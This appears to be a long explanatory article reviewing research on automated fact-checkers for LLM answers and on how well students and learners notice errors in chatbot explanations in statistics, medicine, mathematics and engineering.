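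The step that removes irrelevant claims can hide errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites Song and colleagues' argument that this step also discards many claims that SAFE could have checked. If the LLM labeled Priestley's place of death irrelevant, the error would not count in the score.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 of them. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the human annotators.

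If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7 percent of all claims and the annotators on about 21 percent, not counting any mistakes they shared. The Google DeepMind team called this "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, objected that SAFE may have beaten only underpaid crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers. His objection is fair because the test included no professionals, although few students have one to ask.

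The Google DeepMind team also used SAFE to score 13 language models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT models. Larger models generally made fewer errors, but VentureBeat reports that even the best ones produced a significant number of false claims.

### The newer checkers

Much of the work since SAFE has aimed to reduce the number of searches. *FIRE* (2024) introduced a checker that stops searching as soon as it can reach a verdict on a claim. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, checking 559 claims cost $3.36 and took over four hours using SAFE, compared with $0.34 and an hour and a quarter using FIRE.

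Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) went further in *EAVer* by training a model to manage the whole process. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each. If it is confident about a whole group, it judges the claims from memory. Otherwise it runs a search, writes a short note on the results and uses the note to check every claim in the group. For example, one search about Priestley's life might be enough to check claims about his birth, emigration and death. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 1,447 worked examples that EAVer learned from.

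The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers labeled by human annotators. A false negative here is an unsupported claim that the checker marked as supported.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro F1 | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.62 | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 0.65 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 0.65 | 36.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 0.69 | 48.1% |
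| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 0.71 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 0.72 | 42.1% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 0.74 | 35.9% |

EAVer did best with very few searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro F1 than SAFE, FActScore and FIRE, which all used the same model with search. The comparison isn't quite fair to those three, because it scores only claims worded like one on the human annotators' list. FActScore and FIRE split answers into claims very differently from the annotators, so many of their verdicts didn't count.

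*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids most splitting by keeping each sentence whole, which preserves phrases such as "He believed". It maps how the people, places and things in the sentence are connected. If the map is simple, an LLM judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the LLM judges each connection separately, rewrites the doubtful parts as new claims and searches again.

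ElementCheck saves a lot of work by checking about 18 sentences per answer, where SAFE checked 94 claims. The gain in accuracy is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore, a claim-splitting checker from 2024, on 2,468 sentences that both had judged. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on each label. With two labels, supported and not supported, ElementCheck reached 73.8 percent and VeriScore 74.4 percent, which is no real difference. ElementCheck did better, by 57.1 to 51.8 percent, when the checkers also had to separate false sentences from unsettled ones.

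ElementCheck's results depended heavily on which model acted as the judge. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 56 percent of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13 percent of supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80 percent but wrongly flagged 33 percent, so most of its warnings would be wrong if errors were rare.

### Do flawed human labels make detectors look worse?

Some of the sentences counted as wrongly flagged may in fact be unsupported, because researchers usually score detectors against human labels, and people miss errors too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for two older collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each summary contained anything that its source article didn't support. When the two models and the original label didn't all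 agree, two of the researchers judged the summary again.

| Model | QAGS-C, old labels | QAGS-C, new labels | SummEval, old labels | SummEval, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

Both models' measured accuracy was 2 to 9 percentage points higher with the new labels. When the two models gave the same answer but the original label differed, the researchers agreed with the models in 71 percent of cases on QAGS-C and 87 percent on SummEval.

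The old labels probably did make the models look worse, but the study may exaggerate how much. The two researchers saw the models' explanations before deciding, and a fluent explanation can sway a reader. If the researchers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and the models being tested had two of the five votes. Nobody re-examined the summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes all three shared stayed in the data. For SummEval, the researchers judged only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

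Seo and colleagues found similar problems across 14 benchmarks. They used four LLMs to look for doubtful labels among 1,749 examples, then read the 344 cases where a model had disagreed with the label and given a convincing reason. The label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. For instance, someone who doesn't know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United may not see that an article supports a claim about the club.

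Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the macro F1 of OpenAI's o1 from 0.73 to 0.85. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, dropped from second to fifth place among nine models. Some of o1's rise reflects the removal of hard examples. The change in ranking matters more to a school choosing a tool, because the old labels would have favoured the weaker one.

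EAVer's false negative rate of 36 percent may therefore include some labelling mistakes. It seems unlikely that they account for most of it.

### Where checking against sources goes wrong

A checker's verdict depends on the evidence it finds, so "not supported" can mean that a claim is false, that the source doesn't mention it, or that the checker missed the relevant evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. In seven of them, Wikipedia didn't mention the claim, such as an actor's donations to charity. Another three had wrong labels, typically because the annotators had missed information on a different page.

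Retrieving more text doesn't necessarily help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini received ten search snippets per sentence and caught 16 percent of the unsupported sentences. With twenty snippets it caught 11 percent, and with longer extracts from web pages 9 percent. The researchers suggest that irrelevant material interfered with the checking. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised the share caught to 52 percent.

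The choice of source can also change the verdict, as Huang and colleagues showed with a checker called UFO (discussed in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, 2026). A school textbook might support the claim that Priestley alone discovered oxygen, while a history of chemistry would also credit Scheele.

Some claims can't be checked against any source. "Priestley was the greatest chemist of the century" is an opinion, and there may be no record of what he privately thought on the day of the experiment. VeriScore leaves out claims it classifies as uncheckable. This is sensible, but a student might assume that a claim without a warning is true.

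Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The biography gets a perfect FActScore because every claim in it is supported.

The order of events can mislead too. A mob burned down Priestley's house in 1791, which helps explain why he left England. A biography that made the fire seem to come after the move would hide this connection, even though each event is real when checked separately. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had an LLM rewrite 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes in this way. FActScore's AUROC at telling the accurate versions from the misleading ones was 0.50, the same as guessing. GPT-4o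 mini reached only 0.64 when it read each text as a whole. The researchers' own checker, DoveScore, compares the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by over 8 percent.

DoveScore wouldn't detect that Scheele is missing from Priestley's biography. For that, a checker needs a list of what a good answer should contain. VeriFact, a checker from 2025, builds such lists, but a person or model has to decide what belongs on them. Two papers on news and social media suggest that misleading omissions are common, though neither tested chatbot answers. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), missing background or conditions accounted for 67 percent of misleading news previews, and adding a little of the missing information was often enough to correct them. One sentence about Scheele would do the same for Priestley's biography. *RCMN* (2026) reports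 that models often recognise how readers will interpret a misleading public post, but are much less reliable at explaining how it misleads, especially when it does so by leaving something out.

Finally, the judge may make the same factual errors as the writer. ChatGPT without sources accepted 90 percent of the claims in its own biographies, although people found support for only 58 percent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of EAVer, six newer models judging without sources accepted between 41 and 97 percent of unsupported claims.

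EAVer doesn't search when it is confident about a whole group of claims, so a search can't correct any mistakes in that group. It was wrong about 15 percent of the claims in which it had high confidence. A model might confidently accept a widespread misconception, such as the idea that the oxygen from photosynthesis comes from carbon dioxide. A web search could also return a page that repeats the misconception.

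In January 2026, Leite and colleagues also published a study of how persuasive rewording affects automated fact-checkers.

### VEX-Bench: the cost of checking

A good checker is of little use if it is too expensive to run on everything. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) compared the cost of writing misinformation with the cost of checking it. The benchmark contains 5,880 attempts by seven LLMs to write misleading articles on health, politics, finance and other serious subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked as a fact-checking agent, choosing its own web searches and deciding what to do with the results.

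On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, but writing cost 4.34 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 0.13 cents with Grok 4.1 Fast. Checking was therefore 3.6 times as expensive as writing for Gemini and 169 times as expensive for Grok.

Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, at an assumed 2.5 cents each. Huang and colleagues estimated the rest from the length of the agent's transcripts. A cheaper search service or a more economical checker such as EAVer would lower the cost. At the study's average price, a school could check 1,000 texts for about $179, which is affordable for a sample of pupils' ChatGPT answers but probably not for all of them.

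Spending more money on checking can't settle every claim, because the agent could search only public web pages and some claims would have required an expert or data that isn't public. Some of these claims named real institutions, which made them look easy to confirm.

For its main scores, VEX-Bench has an LLM rate each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how specific its claims are, how authoritative its sources look and how much work it would take to verify. The researchers compared these ratings with those of two people, who also judged the articles without looking anything up. A high score means that an article would probably take up a lot of a fact-checker's time, not that it is false. The final score also depends on how readily a model produced the articles.

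### What a verdict asks of the reader

The student with Priestley's biography might now see two warnings, each with a link to a source. The warning about Boston is easy to act on because the linked page lists Northumberland as the place where Priestley died, and the student can see that the two places differ without knowing any chemistry.

The other warning is that no source supports the claim "Oxygen was air without phlogiston". The linked page confirms that phlogiston doesn't exist, so the student may delete a correct sentence about what Priestley believed. To avoid this, the student would have to compare the checker's claim with ChatGPT's sentence and notice that the checker dropped "He believed that". A tool could make this easier by showing the sentence, the claim and the passage side by side.

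The statement about publication is riskier because it is marked with a tick. A reliable source confirms exactly what ChatGPT wrote, so nothing on the screen would lead the student to look for Scheele.

Links alone are a poor sign of accuracy. In Min and colleagues' study, Perplexity gave citations for 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues found little relation between how credible an article's sources appeared and how many of its claims had support. To check a claim, a student has to open the page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it is about the same thing. A student who doesn't know the subject can still compare names, places and dates, which is enough to correct the error about Boston but wouldn't lead the student to Scheele.

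## A statistics chatbot with planted errors: what 177 learners noticed

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) programmed a chatbot to make errors in an online statistics lesson. They gave learners the two things a student needs to check a chatbot's claim by hand, a reliable source and a reason to open it. The learners still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, and those who encountered errors solved at most half as many practice problems as those who didn't.

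### The lesson and the errors

Tiffany Li, who led the research, is now an assistant professor at Stevens Institute of Technology. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the team built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment like the online course platform Coursera. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they saw fit. They also had access to an online textbook and search engines.

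On a given topic, the chatbot made a specific factual error that the researchers had designed for it. A control group encountered no errors. Every answer had a button under it for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to report any issue they noticed and offered a small bonus to encourage it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chatbot gives the wrong formula for the standard error, which measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the average of the whole population. The correct formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size, but the chatbot's formula divides it by the sample size itself. For 100 exam marks with a standard deviation of 20, the correct answer is 20 ÷ 10, or 2 marks, whereas the chatbot's formula gives 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2.

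A learner may remember that larger samples give more precise averages, and the chatbot's wrong rule seems reasonable because it fits that fact. A learner who checked the textbook would find the error in a minute or two.

### What the errors did to learning

A 15 percent chance of reporting an error means a false negative rate of about 85 percent. Participants who encountered the errors averaged 25 to 30 percent accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66 percent for the control group on the same problems.

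Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also harmed learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to succeed. Learners may have blamed themselves for wrong answers because they didn't know the chatbot had misled them.

The low reporting rate would matter less if many pupils saw the same error. If 30 pupils each had an independent 15 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one would report it, and the teacher could warn the others. But ChatGPT writes a new answer for each pupil, so an error may reach only one of them. Pupils taught by the same teacher also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, which would make their chances of reporting an error less independent.

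### The quasi-experiment and the Bayesian analysis

Li and colleagues call their setting quasi-experimental, which means that, unlike in a randomised experiment, factors other than chance may have influenced who encountered errors. For example, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those who found statistics hard may have asked more questions and seen more errors.

The invented figures below show why this matters. They describe 200 learners in a case where the errors have no effect at all.

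| | Encountered errors | Encountered none |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80 people, 40% accuracy | 20 people, 40% accuracy |
| Well-prepared learners | 20 people, 80% accuracy | 80 people, 80% accuracy |
| Everyone | 48% accuracy | 72% accuracy |

The errors seem to lower results by 24 percentage points, but only because most of the people who encountered them were beginners. Comparing beginners only with other beginners, and well-prepared learners only with each other, removes the gap. Causal inference adjusts for several background differences at once in the same way, but only for those the researchers measured.

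The gap in the real study was at least 30 points. Differences between the groups could explain some of it, but they would have to be even larger than those in the table to explain all of it.

The Bayesian part of the analysis starts with a range of possible values for an unknown number, then gives more weight to the values that fit the data best. Suppose the unknown is the reporting rate, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at first. If learners report 3 of 20 errors, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate lies between 5 and 36 percent. If they report 30 of 200, the range narrows to between 11 and 21 percent. Li and colleagues used this approach to estimate how the errors affected learners with different backgrounds.

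### Why the learners didn't check

The researchers also surveyed and interviewed participants. Some had checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already believed. If they saw no conflict, Li told Stevens News, "they felt there was no need to check."

This strategy fails beginners who know nothing that conflicts with the error, as with the rule for the standard error. It misleads learners who have a misconception, because a correct answer will look suspicious to them and an error that matches the misconception will not.

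Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Li thinks its eloquent, confident tone made it seem competent. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. But people who know more statistics may both trust a chatbot less and spot more errors, so this doesn't prove that distrust helps. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also mention cognitive overload and a focus on short-term gains, and they test whether shorter or less certain answers help.

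The habit of checking only what looks wrong isn't limited to students. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Eleven percent said they checked when it looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The question was open-ended, so others may do this without mentioning it. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

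Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check an answer only when something looks suspicious may never check one whose errors are all hard to spot. One of their respondents had a better rule, which was to look up the answer unless you know the subject well enough to judge it. Under that rule, a beginner in statistics would check nearly everything.

Students may also underestimate how often chatbots are wrong outside their own field. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly reported hallucinations about coding and other technical topics. The paper attributes this to their knowledge of the field, and warns that students' reports probably reflect which errors they can detect more than which are most common.

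Even people who check may run the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. Similarly, a statistics learner who repeats the division 20 ÷ 100 only confirms the arithmetic, when the error is in the rule.

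### Which learners were hit hardest

Li's team found that non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy on the practice problems when they encountered errors.

The result for prior knowledge is the easiest to explain, since someone who already knows how to calculate a standard error can ignore a bad explanation. Language could affect reporting because a non-native speaker may find it harder to notice a subtle error in English, or may notice it but suspect that they have misunderstood the sentence.

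It is less clear why women's accuracy dropped more. Women may have relied more on the chatbot's explanations, or differed from the men in the study in some other way, such as the statistics courses they had taken. This finding is about accuracy on the problems, so it doesn't show that women are generally worse at spotting errors. The subgroups in a study of 177 people are also small, so these differences are less certain than the overall effect.

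Li suggests that instructors not use chatbots when students first meet a concept, but introduce them later, for instance when students revise for a test. This fits the result for prior knowledge, although the experiment didn't compare early with late use. *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis on chatbot help and automatic marking, recommends assessing the likely effects on learners before deploying such tools at all.

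### Reporting an error and noticing it

A learner may notice an error without reporting it. Pressing the button takes time, the bonus was small, and a beginner who suspects an error may not feel sure enough to report it. Some participants may have turned to the textbook instead.

In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed much less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones (average agreement scores of 2.73 and 3.85), but they revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong AI rating (21 percent of cases) as after a correct one (17 percent). Someone looking only at the revisions would have concluded that the experts noticed very little.

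The practice problems provide a separate check on how many of Li and colleagues' learners noticed the errors. Suppose that everyone who noticed an error found the right answer elsewhere and then did as well as the control group, and that everyone else got every problem wrong. Since the control group's accuracy was 60 percent, half of the learners must have noticed for the group to reach 30 percent. But some learners who missed an error must still have solved some problems, so fewer than half can have noticed it and recovered fully. The true share who noticed could therefore be well above 15 percent, but learners can't have corrected errors without reporting them often enough to prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

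Other features of the experiment probably increased reporting. Participants had instructions to look out for problems, a button after every answer as a reminder, and a chance to earn money by finding a problem. A student using ChatGPT for homework has none of these. The 15 percent catch rate also doesn't measure how often learners reported correct answers.

### Planted errors and the ones chatbots make

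The researchers chose errors directly relevant to the lesson's topic. An irrelevant error, such as a wrong birth date for a statistician, would hardly have affected the practice problems. The difference of 30 points or more is therefore the effect of a chatbot making errors about the topic it is teaching. If that happened in one topic out of 20 and the harm stayed within that topic, a learner's average for the course would fall by only about two points. But the harm could spread, because later topics in statistics build on earlier ones.

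The reporting rate also depends on how obvious the planted errors were. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 percent of the AI ratings that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four.

Chatbots make errors about statistical concepts even when no one plants them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) divides the errors in an LLM's feedback on statistics exams into two kinds. Some are easy to notice and mainly waste time. For example, the model rejected the answer €0.30 because it was not written as 30 cents, and it added birds and fish to a question about owners of dogs and cats. Others are convincing but wrong explanations, which a student may absorb without noticing. The errors in Li and colleagues' lesson were evidently closer to the second kind.

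Such errors have probably become much rarer. The Hechinger Report described a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari in which 29 percent of ChatGPT's answers to statistics problems were wrong. Taking the most common of ten answers to each problem cut this to 13 percent. A more recent tutoring study, discussed by the British assessment company No More Marking, had about one error per thousand messages. At 50 messages a lesson, that is one error every 20 lessons, and the company estimates that a student who used the chatbot in every maths lesson might see 12 a year. Human supervisors removed the errors, so the study doesn't show how those errors would have affected the students.

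Current AI tutors still do badly at some tasks. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), published in November, children solved problems in Scratch, a visual programming language, while Google's Gemini watched their screens. Researchers coded 1,170 cases from classrooms. The child had made a mistake in 555 of them, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. In one case it told a child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. Interpreting a screen is harder than explaining a formula, but telling a child that faulty work is correct still misinforms them.

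Educational chatbots also fail in ways other than making false statements. *EduWild* (2026) analyses 900 real conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's planned steps and limits more often than they gave incorrect content.

Li and colleagues' findings about learners may stay relevant longer than any measurement of a chatbot's accuracy. Better models make students less likely to meet errors like the ones in the study's lesson, but don't improve their ability to spot them.

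### Would rarer errors be easier to catch?

Research on other kinds of monitoring suggests that rarer errors would be harder to catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of those cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. The students knew the proportions in advance, and the rarity of cancerous cells made students more inclined to answer "non-cancerous".

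Combining several people's answers didn't solve the problem. At 10 percent, a majority vote of seven did worse than a single student, because a majority tends to be wrong when most individuals are. Practice did help in a second experiment. People labelled images of which 20 percent showed cancerous cells, mixed with other images on which they received feedback. They missed fewer of the cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one.

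*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports the same problem on a much larger scale. Across millions of trials in a smartphone game about airport security, players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

Trust also makes errors harder to notice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system caught more of its failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Similarly, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work on diagrams with a generative AI that made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, and people who saw more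 errors used it less.

None of these people were trying to learn a subject from the system they were monitoring. They also mostly knew what they were looking for, while a statistics learner doesn't know what the error will look like, which should make the learner's task even harder. But a learner who has had ten correct explanations may know enough to notice that the eleventh contradicts them.

Fewer errors would leave learners better off even if they became worse at noticing them. Suppose a chatbot's errors fall from ten per thousand messages to one, while the chance of noticing each error falls from 15 to 5 percent. Unnoticed errors would then fall from 8.5 per thousand messages to 0.95. If learners noticed none, the figure would be one, still far below 8.5 because they had missed most of the original ten.

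## Wrong AI explanations in medicine, mathematics and engineering

The groups in the statistics lesson may have differed from the start. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* by running a randomised trial. They gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundation courses but had not yet done their main clinical placements.

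One group of 37 saw only the questions. A second group also saw a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and a third saw a misleading one. Solan (2026) reports in the news report *Study* that the two kinds of explanation were similar in length and format, and that the misleading ones often drew a wrong conclusion from accurate premises. In an invented example, a tired patient has anaemia with unusually small red blood cells. A misleading explanation could correctly state that a lack of vitamin B12 causes tiredness and anaemia, then wrongly conclude that the patient needs B12. A lack of B12 usually makes red blood cells larger, while small ones are more typical of iron deficiency.

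| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation favoured | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Correct explanations did not significantly change students' accuracy, while misleading ones cut it by more than half. Both kinds made students more confident, even in their wrong answers. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when right than when wrong. Those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not use their confidence to decide which answers to look up.

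The control group's 21 percent is roughly what students would get by guessing, since questions of this kind usually have four or five options. The trial's results therefore apply to students who knew almost none of the answers.

It is also odd that the correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points. Students given misleading explanations chose the wrong option those explanations favoured in about 64 percent of all their answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. If students simply believed whatever they read, correct explanations should have raised accuracy by a similar amount. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed to one option more directly. The trial is good evidence that a plausible wrong explanation can mislead a beginner, but weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless.

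According to Solan, Teng and colleagues also acknowledge that their study may exaggerate the harm a real chatbot would do, because it gave each student explanations that were either all correct or all wrong.

An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compares Teng and colleagues' trial with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues, in which 372 senior medical students used AI tools under the supervision of experienced doctors during a year of clinical placements. Students who engaged more with the tools later had higher AI literacy, which was associated with better critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain the different results. But Xin and colleagues relied on students' self-reports of these skills, and the students in Teng and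 colleagues' trial became more confident without becoming more accurate.

### When the AI is usually right

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, which works out to a net gain of about 3.3 points across all diagnoses. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would reduce the net gain to about 1.9.

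In a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested how nearly 800 people, from laypeople to doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by an LLM improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the AI has to be right more than 62 percent of the time for laypeople to benefit overall. The study's AI was accurate enough for them to benefit, but laypeople improved mainly because they deferred to it, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

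Medical students can benefit a lot from putting their own questions to an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM included the correct diagnosis among their top five in 91.2 percent of cases, compared with 47.1 percent for students without one. The students with an LLM also took longer, about eight and a half minutes per case instead of five.

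These experiments measured how well people did while using the AI. Someone who copies a correct diagnosis from it scores better but may not learn to diagnose the next case alone.

### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, did measure learning. In a preregistered trial, one whose plan the researchers had recorded in advance, 252 learners worked through twelve mathematics problems in an online tutoring system. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions:

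- LLM feedback with no errors
- LLM feedback with errors in half of the comments
- LLM feedback with errors in every comment
- no feedback

Learning gain was the difference between learners' scores on the same questions before and after each lesson. Learners whose feedback was error-free and those whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than those with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

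Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent more time on the problems than those without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the mathematics as a result. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't control who noticed an error, so the extra learning could have another cause. Feedback with an error may also have contained useful correct steps.

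Half-wrong feedback might be worse than entirely wrong feedback because learners can't tell which comments to distrust, but the result could also be due to chance. With about 63 learners per condition, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain, and the lack of a significant gain doesn't show that these learners did worse than those given entirely wrong feedback. None of the conditions resembles a good current chatbot, which is wrong much less than half the time.

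Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, connect the trial to older research on erroneous worked examples. Students who study and correct wrong solutions can gain a deeper understanding than students who see only correct ones. For example, a teacher might show this solution and ask what went wrong:

2(x + 3) = 10, so 2x + 3 = 10, so x = 3.5

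A student who works out that the 2 must also multiply the 3 will get 2x + 6 = 10 and x = 2, and may remember the rule better after seeing it broken. But the student knows from the teacher's question that there is an error. If a chatbot presents the same wrong solution as correct, a student who trusts the chatbot will learn to break the rule.

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) considers whether a tutor's error could help a student learn to think critically if the student catches it. The designers still chose to minimise errors in their AI teaching assistant, because they thought most false feedback was undesirable.

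Tiffany Li, who led the statistics-chatbot study, had earlier co-written *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), in which programming students explained in plain English what a piece of code did. An AI marked each explanation right or wrong, and the students then saw model answers whatever the mark. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, largely because students didn't notice the mistake. Many skimmed or skipped the model answers after being told they were right.

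The opposite error, marking a right answer wrong, harmed learning among surveyed students but not among interviewed students. The interviewed students had to explain their thinking after seeing each mark, which may have protected them. This supports the idea that active thinking limits the harm from an error. It doesn't show that the error taught them anything a correct mark wouldn't have.

### Errors students notice and errors they absorb

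Both kinds of error occurred in a real course. For *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam and received comments from GPT-4, which had the lecturers' correct solutions. Two of the researchers checked all 2,389 comments and found errors in 167 of them (7 percent), or between two and three per student on average. In a later survey, 93 percent of respondents rated the feedback as useful.

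GPT-4 made these errors in about 11 percent of its comments on wrong answers but in under 3 percent of its comments on right ones, so students who didn't know the material were more likely to receive a faulty explanation.

GPT-4 rejected 0.30 euros given in place of 30 cents ten times. Most students should notice this error, but according to the paper, it might still mislead a student who was unsure of the answer.

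In eight comments, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as "dissatisfied", "neutral" and "satisfied"), with nominal variables, whose categories have none (such as eye colours). This error is less obvious because nothing in the comment looks wrong. A student who believes it may conclude that satisfaction ratings have no median.

Students could have caught some errors without knowing more statistics. In 30 comments, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had any children, as the number of children. The question stated what the variable meant, so rereading it would have exposed the error. The researchers expect silent errors to do more lasting damage than noticeable ones, but they did not test what the students learned.

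### Students as judges of ChatGPT's answers

Students can be good at spotting errors when asked to look for them. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions on basic physics, repeating each question 100 times. It answered 76 percent correctly in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so comparing repeated answers would not have revealed the errors.

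The researchers then showed four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with a short explanation, to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
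| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study rejected 92.1 percent of the wrong solutions, but also 21.1 percent of the correct ones. At these rates, if only 5 percent of the solutions were wrong, about four out of five rejections would be mistakes. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions, which seems harsh given how many the students caught.

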